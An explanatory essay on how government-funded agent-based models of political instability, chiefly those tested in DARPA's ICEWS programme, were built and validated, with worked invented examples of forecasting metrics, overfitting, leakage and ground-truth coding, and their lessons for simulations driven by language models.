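# Validating simulated societies as political forecasters: the record of government-funded agent-based models and what it means for forecasting AI's effects

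## Simulated societies, political forecasts and what validation means

An agent-based model is a computer program in which many simulated actors, or agents, follow individual decision rules, and group outcomes arise from their interaction. Agents may represent people, households, political factions or governments. Social scientists use these models to study events that no single participant controls, such as the spread of a local protest across a country. From the 2000s, the US government funded models with simulated leaders, factions and citizens, hoping for months of warning before a rebellion or another crisis. The Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA started in 2007, tested some of them alongside statistical models.

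A language-model society is an agent-based model in which a large language model chooses what each simulated person or organisation says and does. The record of older agent-based models is relevant to these societies because they still have to be validated by comparing the simulated outcome with a real one that the modellers did not build into the model.

### A country with four factions

Suppose a country has four factions, each with a grievance level from 0 to 10. The miners start at 7, the students at 5, the farmers at 3 and the civil servants at 1. Each faction protests in a given month if its grievance level, plus 2 points for every other faction that protested the month before, is at least 7.

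In the first month only the miners protest. In the second the students reach 5 + 2 = 7 and join them. The farmers reach only 3 + 2 = 5 that month, but in the third month, with two factions already protesting, they reach 3 + 4 = 7 and join too. The civil servants follow in the fourth month with 1 + 6 = 7. The miners' strike has become a national protest, although the programmer wrote no rule about national protests.

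If the students' grievance starts at 4 instead of 5, they reach 6 in the second month and stay at home. The farmers stay at home as well, and the miners protest alone for as long as the program runs. A one-point change in one faction's grievance is enough to change the outcome, and in a model of a real country somebody has to estimate that value.

Modellers usually add some randomness, for instance by letting each grievance drift a little every month, and then run the program many times. If a national protest breaks out in 300 runs out of 1,000, they can report a probability of 30%. That number describes the program but may not describe the country, which matters once people start to take advice from models. *Exploring the Past, Anticipating the Future* (Schneider, Gleditsch and Carey, 2010) describes a model of the war in Afghanistan by Armando Geller and Shah Jamal Alam, in which simulated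 Afghans form solidarity groups and each group sides with the Afghan army, the Taliban or the international force. Geller and Alam concluded from it that the international force would succeed through advanced technology, whatever the local population thought, and that a "hearts and minds" strategy was of limited use. A commander who acted on that conclusion would be risking lives on the assumption that the simulated groups resembled the real ones.

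### Checking the program and checking the world

Verification means checking that a program does what its designers specified. In the four-faction model, a programmer would confirm that students with a total of 6 stay at home and students with a total of 7 do not. The program could pass every such check and still be useless as a guide to any country, because the checks don't use any facts about countries.

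Validation means checking the model against facts about the world that nobody used to build it. Modellers sometimes offer a weaker test, face validity, in which experts or users judge whether a model's behaviour looks realistic. Agreement with published findings can be weak evidence too. In the same set of articles, Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Mark Rouleau present a general model of rebellion, MASON RebeLand, in which half-democratic regimes are less stable than autocracies or full democracies. Earlier statistical studies had found the same. The match is reassuring, but those findings were available to the designers while they were choosing the model's rules.

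The most important condition in that definition is that nobody used the facts to build the model. A modeller with ten years of protest records can keep adjusting grievance levels until the simulated protests match the real ones, and with enough adjustable numbers a close fit is almost guaranteed. Michael Ward, a political scientist whose group built one of the ICEWS models, warns in *Can We Predict Politics?* (2016) that researchers who use all their data end up with a model that fits those data and may fit nothing else. The usual remedy is for modellers to build and tune the model on part of the record, the training data, and for an evaluator to score it on the withheld remainder. In ICEWS, according to *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)* (O'Brien, 2008), a briefing by the programme's manager at DARPA, the teams received records for 1998 to 2004, and DARPA withheld those for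 2005 and 2006.

The withheld years were already over when the teams started work in October 2007, so their predictions were backcasts, meaning predictions of past events that the evaluators had withheld from the model. A forecast is a prediction recorded before the event can be known. Backcasts are quick and cheap because the outcomes already exist, but researchers may remember those outcomes. Someone who remembers which governments were unstable in 2006 may unintentionally favour the variables that pick them out. This is one form of leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model before it predicts. Recording forecasts in advance prevents this form of leakage, but evaluators must then wait for the outcomes. DARPA planned to use backcasts in the first phase and real-time forecasts in the second.

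### Ten countries, four kinds of result

To score a model, evaluators need an event of interest, a defined kind of political event that the model must predict will or will not occur in a given place and period. "Rising tension" is too vague, because two careful readers could disagree afterwards about whether tension rose. Ward's example of a good question, from a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, is whether Kim Jong Un would preside at the May 1 parade in Pyongyang in 2014. Evaluators score the predictions against the ground truth, which is the coded record of what happened.

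Take ten invented countries and one three-month period. The event of interest is a rebellion, and three of the ten countries have one. The model's calls come out like this:

| | Rebellion | No rebellion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's call: "yes" | 2 hits | 2 false alarms | 4 |
| Model's call: "no" | 1 miss | 5 correct "no" calls | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Accuracy is the share of all calls that were right, here 7 out of 10 (2 hits and 5 correct "no" calls), or 70%. Precision is the share of "yes" calls that were right, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of actual events that the model called, here 2 out of 3, or 67%. *Quantitative Forecasting of Political Conflict* (Schrodt, 2013) lists the same three measures as the evaluation criteria for ICEWS.

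In this example, an accuracy of 70% is no better than that of a naive baseline, a forecast that needs no model. Forecasting "no rebellion" for all ten countries is also right seven times out of ten, because the base rate, the share of all cases in which the event occurs, is 30%. The same forecast is even more accurate for rarer events. If one country in twenty has a rebellion, it is right 95% of the time. But its recall is zero because it misses every rebellion, so evaluators ask for recall as well as accuracy. They also ask for precision, because forecasting a rebellion everywhere gives perfect recall but a precision of only 30% in the ten-country example.

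Ward says one of the main lessons of the forecasting tournaments is that forecasters need to know base rates. As an example, Ward asks whether a protest of 1,000 people in Cairo's Tahrir Square is unusual or happens every month. Without knowing that, a forecaster can't tell whether such a protest is a warning.

A tougher baseline is to predict the same as last quarter. Suppose two of the three rebellions were already under way in the previous quarter, the third is new, and none has ended. This baseline then has two hits, one miss and no false alarms, for an accuracy of 90%, a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%. It beats the model on accuracy and precision and ties on recall. Yet it can never predict an onset, the start of an event where there was none in the period before, and onsets are usually what a government wants to hear about. The model's two hits might include the new rebellion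 or might both be old ones. The table is the same in both cases, so anyone judging a forecasting record needs separate results for onsets.

Some models produce probabilities instead of a "yes" or "no". These forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a rebellion a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Stating the base rate of 30% for each of the ten countries gives (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. A model that scores above 0.21 on these cases has done worse than someone who knew only how common rebellions are.

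### Who paid, and for what

American defence agencies have wanted political forecasts since the Vietnam War. In the mid-1960s Jeffrey Milstein, a graduate student at Stanford, began collecting figures on troops, bombing sorties, casualties, defections and political support, and used them in computer simulations of the war's escalation. Ward reports that many policymakers read Milstein's working papers. According to Schrodt, between 1965 and 1980 DARPA funded the development of event data, which are coded records of who did what to whom and when.

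Schneider and colleagues date the end of the first wave of forecasting to the late 1980s. Ward blames the decline on the influence of Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist who held that theories exist to explain and need not predict.

Governments returned to the idea partly because expert judgement had disappointed them. Policymakers and intelligence agencies relied on country experts for most of the period after 1945, and the experts' failure to predict major events pushed officials towards models, according to *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* (2008), a report from the United States Institute of Peace. From the mid-1990s several US agencies jointly funded statistical forecasts of state failure, work that continued as the Political Instability Task Force. DARPA then ran a six-month trial, the Pre-Conflict Anticipation and Shaping initiative,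 in which ten teams applied quantitative and computational models to the instability of nation-states (Popp, Kaisler and colleagues, *Assessing nation-state instability and failure*, 2006).

ICEWS was much bigger. DARPA asked for bids in February 2007, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA program to develop computer system to forecast wars* describes a three-phase plan to build and test forecasting models, add tools for choosing a response, and then try the whole system with a military command in the field. The first phase covered 29 countries in US Pacific Command's area. Lockheed Martin (2007) announced a 15-month, $1.3 million contract for that phase and promised predictions that were more than 80% accurate. Its team included four universities, a national laboratory and several small firms. The University of Pennsylvania worked on agent-based models, the universities of Kansas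 and Washington worked on statistical ones, and some of the firms built Bayesian models, which revise a probability as evidence comes in.

The Office of Naval Research took over funding from DARPA and paid for the work until 2013. Over those years the system's coverage grew from Asia and the Pacific to 167 countries. The event data behind it became public in 2015.

Published figures for the cost differ slightly, perhaps because they use different cut-off dates. Schrodt gives $40 million for 2007 to 2011. Noah Shachtman of *Wired*, quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Political Models vs. Current Events* (2011), put DARPA's spending at $38 million. Shachtman also reported that US military and intelligence agencies had spent more than $125 million in three years on computer models meant to forecast political unrest, and that $90 million had gone from the Office of the Secretary of Defense to more than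 50 research laboratories. Because that $90 million paid for basic tools and theories, the $125 million is a poor guide to government spending on working forecasting systems, and a worse one to spending on simulated societies.

Mark Abdollahian, whose company had built dozens of predictive models for government agencies, told *Wired* that the models did better than human estimates, "but not by much", and likened the advantage to a four per cent edge at blackjack. An edge of that size is hard to detect, because with a hundred independent forecasts and a true accuracy of 80%, luck alone typically shifts the measured score by about four percentage points in either direction.

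### What "failed" covers

In December 2008 O'Brien reported that only one contractor, Lockheed Martin, had passed the gates of the first phase, the minimum scores that DARPA required before it would continue. Lockheed Martin's system combined agent-based, statistical and Bayesian models, so its pass doesn't show whether the simulated societies would have passed without the statistics. The other contractors' forecasts may still have been better than a naive baseline, but checking this would require their scores.

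Critics have also said that a system "failed" when it missed events outside its test. One of the original ICEWS teams complained in *Prediction versus Explanation?* (Predictive Heuristics, 2013) that *Wired* had criticised the system for missing the Arab Spring when the project covered only Asia. The complaint is fair, since no one had asked the system to forecast events in Egypt, though Shachtman's article did mention that there were no plans to use it in the Middle East.

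A model can forecast well without helping anyone decide what to do. According to *Estimating State Instability* (2012), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, quantitative methods had helped to give warning but not to develop policies, plans or strategies for dealing with a crisis.

Claims of success need the same care. On its product page, *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, Lockheed Martin calls the system "validated" and puts the accuracy of its forecasting component above 90%, but gives no base rate, precision or recall.

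## How the government-funded models turned factions into forecasts

Two groups at the University of Pennsylvania built simulated countries for the US government, based on different ideas of what a country consists of. Barry Silverman, a systems engineer, led the work on StateSim, in which a few dozen detailed leaders and follower types compete for power and money. Ian Lustick, a political scientist, covered a grid with thousands of very simple agents that respond to their neighbours. Both approaches produce a number between 0 and 1 for an event such as a rebellion. That number depends on many settings that people chose by hand or adjusted until the output looked right, and anyone judging it needs to know roughly how many there were.

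### Profiling a leader

StateSim has three layers. PMFserv simulates one person's perception, stress, emotions and decisions; under extreme stress, for example, an agent can only cower or flee. FactionSim places these simulated people in factions, and StateSim adds a country's institutions, economy and population. A model usually has tens of ethnic and political groups and a few dozen leaders, follower types and officials, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *StateSim* fact sheet. *Holistically Evaluating Agent Based Social System Models* (Bharathy and Silverman, 2012) describes a model of Thailand with a military, a bureaucracy, a royal family, a Buddhist majority and a Muslim minority in the south. The model divides the Buddhists into rural poor and urban elite, and the Muslims into moderates and radicals.

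A simulated leader's character consists of three trees of values. The goal tree holds short-term needs, which for a leader are gaining or protecting power. The standards tree covers the methods the leader is willing to use, and the preference tree holds long-term wishes about the world. Every branch has a weight, and the weights of branches with the same parent add up to 1. Many of the branches come from the work of the political psychologist Margaret Hermann, who studied more than 122 national leaders and identified seven important traits, including the need for power and distrust of others.

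Country experts supplied the weights. Silverman, Silverman and colleagues (2020) report in *StateSim* that the team paid three experts per country to fill in an online questionnaire of 80 tables, which took a real specialist three to five days. The team then compared the experts' answers with each other and with about four dozen databases.

For one question, an expert rates a leader's sensitivity to human life from 1 (strictly avoids endangering non-combatants) to 7 (willing to hurt them). The formula (S − 1)/6 converts the rating S into a weight. In Bharathy and Silverman's worked example, the expert answers 3, so sensitivity to life gets a weight of 0.33 and its opposite gets 0.67. These weights look reversed, because a 3 is on the humane side of the scale and sensitivity to life should therefore get the larger weight. The error may exist only in the printed example. If it is also in the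 software, it would be hard to notice, because the simulated leader would only be harsher than the expert meant.

The team also compared rival explanations of each leader's behaviour in an evidence table. *Challenges of Country Modeling with Databases, Newsfeeds, and Expert Surveys* (Silverman, Bharathy and Kim, 2008) illustrates this with Richard the Lionheart. The possible motives for his wars were expanding his kingdom, protecting it, getting rich, serving God and love of fighting. He sold land he had conquered and spent most of his reign outside England, which counts against a wish to rule. He reportedly said he would mortgage London to pay for his battles. Love of war ranked first, followed by wealth and then the wish to govern.

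In its simplest form, an explanation's score is the average of the following product over all the pieces of evidence:

support × reliability × penalty

Support runs from −1 (the evidence refutes the explanation) to +1 (the evidence fully supports it). The penalty is 1 for supporting evidence and 20 for contradicting evidence. Suppose three items with a reliability of 0.9 support an explanation at 0.8, and one doubtful item with a reliability of 0.5 counts against it at −0.2. The three supporting items contribute a total of 2.16 and the doubtful one contributes −2, which almost cancels them and leaves the average of the four at 0.04.

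The designers had a sensible reason for a heavy penalty, since people tend to look for evidence that confirms their first idea. But they explain its size only as "an order of magnitude". With a penalty of 10 instead of 20, the same evidence would score 0.29.

### One decision, worked through

Each faction has economic, security and political stocks of resources, which the designers call tanks. The leader uses the economic and security tanks to please followers and win allies. The political tank depends on how strongly followers choose to belong to the faction, so a leader who moves too far from their wishes loses support. Each turn, a leader can talk, for instance by threatening or mediating, or act by attacking another faction, defending their own, or investing in their own faction or an ally.

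In textbook game theory a leader would add up the resources gained and subtract the cost of getting them. Silverman and colleagues use a longer rule:

Payoff = R + Q − CstA − |K| + emV

R stands for resources that nobody contests, Q for the resources at stake and CstA for the cost of the action. K measures how the action affects relationships with other factions, and the bars mean that only the size of that effect counts. The last term, emV, is the action's emotional value, which is positive if the action fits the leader's value trees and negative if it conflicts with them.

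In this example, which is invented along with its numbers, a prime minister faces unrest in a border province and can either raid the rebels' camps or pay for roads and schools there. The emotional value of each option depends on w, the weight of sensitivity to life in the prime minister's standards tree. It is 6 − 12w for the raid and 12w − 6 for the roads and schools.

| | Raid | Roads and schools |
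|---|---|---|
| Uncontested resources | 20 | 20 |
| Resources at stake | +10 | +5 |
| Cost of action | −5 | −3 |
| Relationships | −3 | −1 |
| Payoff before emotion | 22 | 21 |
| Payoff if w = 0.33 | 24 | 19 |
| Payoff if w = 0.67 | 20 | 23 |

The prime minister raids the camps if the weight w is 0.33, and the province gets its roads if w is 0.67. An expert's answer of 3 on the questionnaire can lead to either result, depending on which way round the formula reads the scale. Even with the scale the right way round, changing the answer by one point can reverse the decision. An answer of 3 stops the raid, while an answer of 4 gives w = 0.5 and a payoff of 22 against 21, so the raid goes ahead.

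The full rule also multiplies an action's value by the chance of success and by the strength of the relationships involved, and it carries over fading emotions from earlier events. The program then picks the action with the highest total. Most StateSim leaders look only one step ahead, because a leader facing just two rivals already has trillions of possible strategies.

### From simulated acts to a likelihood of rebellion

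Followers respond to what leaders do. They can give a faction money, vote for it or fight for it, or they can disagree with it, join its opponents, resist without violence or rebel. After the raid, some villagers who disagreed with the government may start to oppose it openly, and some who already opposed it may start to fight.

The program counts such acts in each simulated quarter and groups them into indicators, about two dozen for each event of interest. The indicators for rebellion include complaints by members of a minority about discrimination, low-level government violence against that minority, and large attacks by either side on the other. Some indicators come from a separate population of thousands of simple agents, a model of Lustick's type that runs underneath the detailed simulated leaders.

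Suppose, for simplicity, that rebellion has only three indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the quarter after the raid, complaints of discrimination score 0.8, government violence 0.5 and large attacks 0.7. If their weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the likelihood of rebellion is 0.24 + 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.69. If the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it is 0.16 + 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.60. In the main results, Bharathy and Silverman treated scores of 0.65 or more as a "yes" and scores of 0.35 or less as a "no", and dropped everything in between. The same simulated quarter therefore counts as a predicted rebellion under the first set of weights but is dropped under the second.

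The team ran the model over past years and adjusted the weights to bring the simulated events closer to the real ones. They then used the same weights for the years they had to predict, and averaged each prediction over 12 runs.

A likelihood of 0.69 from this procedure is a weighted score, not the share of simulated histories that contained a rebellion. Nothing in the procedure ensures that real rebellions follow such scores 69% of the time.

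### Lustick's virtual countries

Lustick began with a theory, held by many social scientists, that people have several identities at once, such as Kurd, Muslim, socialist or loyal citizen, and that circumstances affect which one they act on. Scholars had shown this in many case studies but had made much less progress in explaining when a shared identity spreads, hardens or collapses. *PS-I* (Lustick, 2002) presents software of the same name, short for "Political Science-Identity", for experimenting with that question.

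Each agent occupies a square on a grid and has a repertoire of identities, one of which is active. At each step, the agent adds up the influence behind each identity in its immediate neighbourhood, including its own. It then adds the identity's bias, a country-wide number that changes over time as the identity becomes more or less attractive. If the total for another identity in its repertoire is high enough, the agent switches to it.

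In this invented example, which uses a simplified rule, an agent adopts the identity in its repertoire with the highest total. The agent is loyal to the regime but also has traditional Islam in its repertoire. Three of its eight neighbours are active on the regime identity and four on traditional Islam. Traditional Islam has a bias of +1, and the regime identity has a bias of 0. If everyone has an influence of 1, the regime scores 4, counting the agent itself, and Islam scores 5, so the agent switches. If one of the three regime neighbours is a senior official with an influence of 3, the regime scores 6 and the agent stays loyal.

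Lustick's main illustration was Middle East Polity, a composite of Egypt, Iraq, Tunisia, Syria and Jordan with about 2,260 agents inside its borders. Most could choose among six identities. Officials had an influence of 2, 3 or 4 and stood close together so that they kept one another and the agents around them loyal. "Fanatics" never changed their identity.

Political events had their own rules. A secession could begin only if at least 10% of the country's agents were active on an identity other than the dominant one and no more than 20% of those agents had the dominant identity in their repertoires.

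Every run of Middle East Polity started from the same arrangement of agents, but the changing biases sent each run down a different path. Lustick compared large batches of these runs. His group later applied the method to real countries with a successor, V-SAFT (the Virtual Strategic Analysis and Forecasting Tool). Alcorn, Garces and Hicken's *VirThai* bases its predictions for Thailand in 2011 on the distribution of outcomes across such batches. Unlike StateSim's weighted score, this kind of forecast is a frequency, but it only measures how often an outcome occurred in the simulations.

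The University of Pennsylvania's *Replication Materials for "The simulation manifesto"* page explains this approach by treating the actual course of events as one sample from a large set of possible ones. This view of history is reasonable, but it makes the models harder to refute, because a coup in 2011 would have been compatible with a forecast of either 12% or 60%. Distinguishing a good model from a bad one would require a long series of forecasts.

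To model real countries, the group also needed a way to translate identities into politics. Lustick, Alcorn and colleagues describe their module for this, the "dynamic political hierarchy", in *From Theory to Simulation*. It combines theories of cross-cutting cleavages (people who disagree about religion may agree about land), nested institutions (a citizen can reject the government and still accept the constitution) and loyalties that change over time. The module sorts groups by how far they stand from those in power, and their position affects whether they oppose the government by legal protest or by violence.

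Suppose the rulers of a country are urban Buddhists. Rural Buddhists share an identity with them and can hope to join a coalition, so they campaign and march. A rural Muslim movement that shares no identity with the rulers has less to gain from legal politics, so its members are more likely to take up arms. If the rural Buddhists win office during a run, the urban ones become the legal opposition, and the Muslim movement shares a rural identity with the government.

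### Counting the settings

Silverman's team estimated that each character's value trees had more than fifty parameters, so a country with 24 profiled characters would need over 1,200 numbers for the trees alone. That count excludes each faction's starting resources, its relations with other groups and the level of corruption in every ministry. Bharathy and Silverman, citing the political scientist Scott de Marchi, estimated that the "feature space" of such models has around 1,000 dimensions, or things that can vary.

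Experts filled in most of these numbers without trying to reproduce particular events, which limits the scope for fitting. But the team tuned the indicator weights to the historical record. Two dozen indicators for each of five kinds of event make about 120 weights. Bharathy and Silverman give the training period as 1998 to 2003, which would provide 120 yes-or-no outcomes per country (five kinds of event over 24 quarters). Silverman and colleagues say the training data covered only 2002 and 2003, which would leave 40. Many of those outcomes repeat the previous quarter's, so there is even less independent information.

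The model has about as many weights as outcomes, so a good fit to the training years is weak evidence for it. However, Bharathy and Silverman report that similar countries tended to have the same weights, which would be surprising if the tuning had only picked up accidents of each country's history.

People also adjusted the models less formally. In 2020 Silverman built a model of Belarus in two hours, using a program that filled in many of the settings from public databases. The simulated citizens protested and went on strike, as real Belarusians were doing, but the simulated government, unlike the real one, did not arrest or torture demonstrators. Silverman and colleagues remark that a few minutes of "tweaking" the government leader could turn this into a robust model. The model might well match events after that, but only because someone had adjusted the leader to fit what had already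 been reported.

Lustick's agents follow much simpler rules, but modelers still have to set them up. Middle East Polity's designers used expert knowledge of the region to choose where each identity was common, who had influence and how large the repertoires were. The thresholds for secession were also choices. If the threshold were 15% instead of 10%, a run in which the movement stalled at 12% would no longer count as a secession.

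The number of settings matters even if the model fits, because different settings can produce the same result. Systems theory calls this equifinality. Suppose, in another invented example, that a modeller has only two indicators of rebellion, complaints of discrimination and army attacks, and that in the past they always rose and fell together.

| Quarter | Complaints | Army attacks | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Score with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
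|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, quiet | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Past, rebellion | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| New, army withdrawn | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

Both sets of weights fit the past perfectly, and more data of the same kind could not distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when the two indicators diverge, in which case one set predicts a rebellion and the other peace. A model with 1,000 settings has far more ways to fit the past for the wrong reasons. For example, a harsh leader with low weights on violence can produce the same score as a mild leader with high ones.

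Bharathy and Silverman recognize this problem and check the model at least one level below the headline event, for example by comparing a simulated leader's decisions with the real leader's. This rules out some wrong mechanisms, but it works less well for things nobody can observe, such as grievance, for which they had to use deaths and injuries in the conflict as a stand-in.

### Detail or simplicity

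Modellers have slogans for the two sides of this dispute. Under KISS, "keep it simple, stupid", they add a complication only if they can justify it. Under KIDS, "keep it descriptive, stupid", they start with a model as realistic as the evidence and budget allow, then simplify it if experience supports doing so. Bharathy and Silverman favour KIDS but call the division artificial, since the right amount of detail depends on the model's purpose.

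They object to simple models mainly because these ignore much of what experts know about a country and replace it with assumptions, some plainly false. A detailed model also lets users see how it reached a result. In StateSim, an analyst can trace a high rebellion score to the indicators behind it, the acts behind those, and the agents responsible. The analyst can also question an agent. In one example, the simulated leader of the radical Muslims in southern Thailand responds with a summary of his followers' living conditions and the services they are denied.

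I would put less weight on this than the designers do.

Such answers explain why the simulated rebellion broke out, but the real one may have had other causes. Inspection also has practical limits. Outsiders can download the files and script for Lustick's 2013 model of Bangladesh from a University of Pennsylvania page, but according to that page, they can't reproduce the exact results without additional infrastructure.

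Fitting 120 outcomes is stronger evidence for a model with five settings than for one with 1,000, because fewer settings leave fewer ways to produce a fit. Users of the smaller model can also try every reasonable combination of settings and see which ones change the answer. Lustick defended his own simplified simulated country by comparing it to the model aircraft on which engineers test wing designs. Those aircraft cannot fly, and he argued that a model of identity politics can likewise leave out most of the economy and still be instructive. But engineers can use well-tested physics to decide which features of an aircraft to leave out of a wind tunnel, and nobody has an equivalent for Middle Eastern politics. Lustick accepted a version of this limit in 2002, when he wrote that such an abstract model could not make "point predictions" for any particular country.

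Agent-based modellers originally hoped to outperform statistical models. Lustick cited a critique by the political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng of the State Failure Task Force, the US government's statistical forecasting project. King and Zeng argued that, after standard corrections, the project's model would have identified none of the state failures, while always predicting no failure would have been right for 98.3% of country-years. By 2020 Silverman and colleagues had conceded that statistical models would always be faster and more accurate than theirs. In ICEWS, the statistical modellers had covered about 200 countries with a handful of variables, while the StateSim team had finished four countries.

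The remaining claim was that detailed models can answer what-if questions. Silverman and colleagues recommend using statistics to find the next country in crisis, then simulating that country to compare responses. Lustick's group has asked whether fewer Syrian civilians would have died between 2011 and 2014 if the West had united behind the rebels. Silverman's team simulated Latvia with full NATO support, with wavering support and with none. Economic and political attacks increased as support fell, and Russian forces overran the country when it had no support.

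The Latvian result may be correct, but much of it came from the assumptions. The team had given Russia a type of agent it had designed to wear a state down through economic pressure and local proxies, and there was no historical NATO withdrawal from Latvia to compare the result with. What-if questions therefore depend more on having the right mechanism than forecasts do, since a forecast can succeed as long as old patterns last. In the two-indicator example, a government that trusted the wrong weights would withdraw its army and still face a rebellion.

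## Fixing the events and holding back the answers: how DARPA tested the models

Because a model with 1,000 settings can fit almost any past, DARPA had to test the ICEWS models on years of data it had held back. The scores depended on DARPA's decisions about which events to count, which countries and dates to include, who would establish what had happened, and when a probability would be judged right or wrong.

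### Five kinds of event

DARPA officials originally wanted forecasts of riots and rebellions, regime changes, economic collapses, insurgencies, government repression, civil wars and conflicts between countries, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. By the end of the first phase, they had settled on five events of interest. The definitions below condense those in O'Brien's briefing, and the examples are well-known cases from the region.

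| Event of interest | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | Organised opposition that seeks autonomy or independence | The Tamil Tigers' war for a separate state in Sri Lanka |
| Insurgency | Organised opposition that seeks to overthrow the central government | The Maoist campaign against the monarchy in Nepal |
| Ethnic or religious violence | Violence between groups that is not aimed specifically at the government | Fighting between Christians and Muslims in Indonesia's Maluku islands |
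| Domestic political crisis | Significant opposition to the government, short of rebellion or insurgency | Strikes and street clashes between supporters of Bangladesh's two main parties |
| International crisis | Conflict between states, or tension that could lead to it | The dispute over North Korea's nuclear test in 2006 |

Rebels and insurgents may fight in the same way, and only their aims separate them, so a coder has to decide what a movement really wants. The definition of rebellion, read literally, also covers a separatist party that only contests elections.

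*ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set* (Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues, 2015), a later version of the record, closes that gap by requiring active, violent opposition with substantial arms. It also widens the definition of an international crisis to include a state's conflict with a group based abroad, if the state sends 1,000 or more ground troops across the border. If a state sends 2,000 soldiers into a neighbouring country to attack guerrillas based there, and the neighbour does not object, that is an international crisis under the 2015 definition but not under the 2008 one, which covers only conflict and tension between states. A model that predicted a crisis would be right under the later definition and wrong under the earlier one.

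The teams also had to forecast the highest intensity of conflict in each country, on a scale from 0 to 4 that DARPA took from the Heidelberg Institute for International Conflict Research. Level 0 means no crisis, 2 means sporadic violence, 3 means repeated and organised violence, and 4 means war. Level 1 was probably not used, because O'Brien does not define it and says that teams estimated four probabilities for each country.

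### Twenty-nine countries

Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2012) explain in *Stepping into the Future* that the test covered the countries with more than 500,000 people in the US Pacific Command's area of responsibility. These countries range from the Comoros and Fiji to China, India and Russia, and have about half of the world's population. Ward and colleagues note that the set is not a random sample.

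The 29 countries tested include Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore, where "no rebellion" is a safe forecast. Over two test years of four quarters each, a model makes 232 forecasts for each kind of event. If five of the countries had a rebellion throughout both years, 40 of the 232 outcomes would be "yes", and a forecaster who always said "no" would be right 83% of the time. The 232 forecasts also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because a model could get them all right by identifying those five countries once and repeating the same forecasts every quarter.

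DARPA never tested the simulated societies on their own across all the countries. Lustick's models covered only six countries and Silverman's only four, all of which O'Brien calls "hard". Their accuracy is therefore not comparable with that of a statistical model that DARPA scored on easier countries, such as Singapore, as well as on hard ones, such as Sri Lanka.

### Who decided what had happened

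DARPA supplied the ground truth, but accounts of who coded it differ. Bharathy and Silverman write in their main text that subject-matter experts coded the events from real data, but in a footnote they write that the providers of the official data had extracted it with automatic classifiers. Schrodt (2010), in *Automated Production of High-Volume, Near-Real-Time Political Event Data*, cites an article by O'Brien and names one source as VRA, a company whose software turns news reports into coded events. The accounts are compatible if software sorted the news first and people then judged whether it amounted to, say, a rebellion.

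The predictions also relied heavily on news. The contractors collected 6.5 million stories from 75 sources, and Schrodt's program TABARI turned many of them into event data. Schrodt describes how such programs can mistake other news for conflict. Reports on the football World Cup refer to teams by country name and use words like "battle", and articles about Second World War anniversaries can look like a new conflict between the United States, Germany and Japan. In quiet countries such as Australia, up to a third of the stories were about sport.

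Programmers can filter out most of these mistakes. It is a more serious problem if foreign reporters ignore a province, because the model's inputs and the official record then both show calm there. A model can score well against that record by predicting what newspapers will cover.

Human coders would not have removed the problem entirely. Ward and colleagues report that a later coding program raised the precision of the event data from 50% to over 70%, while the best human coders reach about 80%. These figures are for individual events, and many of the errors should cancel out over a three-month period.

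A modeller who helps to decide whether a rebellion occurred should not know what the model predicted. The creators of the 2015 data set include O'Brien, who ran the programme, and Lustick, Ward and Steve Shellman, whose groups built some of the models. That doesn't mean the modellers coded the events for the original test.

A later programme, *Open Source Indicators (OSI)*, offered outsiders more help in checking such decisions. It was run by IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, and judged teams on the warnings they delivered about real events. Reed's *Open Source Indicators Project* provides a handbook to the ground truth for the test, which covered civil unrest, disease outbreaks and elections.

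### Which years, and what the teams knew about them

The official split in O'Brien's briefing withheld 2005 and 2006, but Bharathy and Silverman describe testing StateSim on 2004 to 2006. The StateSim team most likely chose to set 2004 aside as well. O'Brien's dates are the better guide to the official test because O'Brien ran it.

If so, four of the twelve quarters in StateSim's published test came from 2004, a year whose outcomes DARPA had already handed out. There is no sign that the team misused them, but readers have to trust that it didn't, whereas for the other two years they only need to trust that DARPA held the outcomes back.

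DARPA could withhold its coded record of 2005 and 2006, but not the news coverage of those years. Schrodt quotes O'Brien as saying that the contractors' news collection ran from 1998 to 2006. The contractors had a legitimate use for the later stories, because a forecast for July 2006 made six months ahead needs the news up to January. But the collection also contained the reports from July. O'Brien's briefing describes no check that each forecast used only stories available by the date it would have been made.

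StateSim's test on Thailand openly used later information. The team entered the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 as an outside event, and the simulated likelihood of rebellion fell early in 2005, which Bharathy and Silverman regard as consistent with what happened. This may be a fair test of whether simulated Thais respond to a disaster as real ones do, but as a test of forecasting it involves leakage, because nobody in mid-2004 could have known the tsunami was coming.

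### The two-thirds rule

For every country and quarter, the teams gave a probability for each of the five events six months ahead. A probability of at least two-thirds counted as "yes" and one of at most one-third as "no". Anything in between was no forecast. O'Brien illustrates the rule with these figures for Bangladesh:

| Quarter | Insurgency | Call | International crisis | Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
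| 2005, first | 0.0004 | No | 0.4657 | None |
| 2005, second | 0.2269 | No | 0.4657 | None |
| 2005, third | 0.0682 | No | 0.0438 | No |
| 2005, fourth | 0.1720 | No | 0.0438 | No |
| 2006, first | 0.9992 | Yes | 0.4657 | None |
| 2006, second | 0.4501 | None | 0.4116 | None |
| 2006, third | 0.1695 | No | 0.8099 | Yes |
| 2006, fourth | 0.9999 | Yes | 0.8099 | Yes |

The rule treats 0.8099 and 0.9999 alike, so it doesn't reward well-judged confidence. The insurgency column needs better-judged confidence, because its probability goes from near certainty to 17% and back within a year. Organised attempts to overthrow a government seldom come and go that fast.

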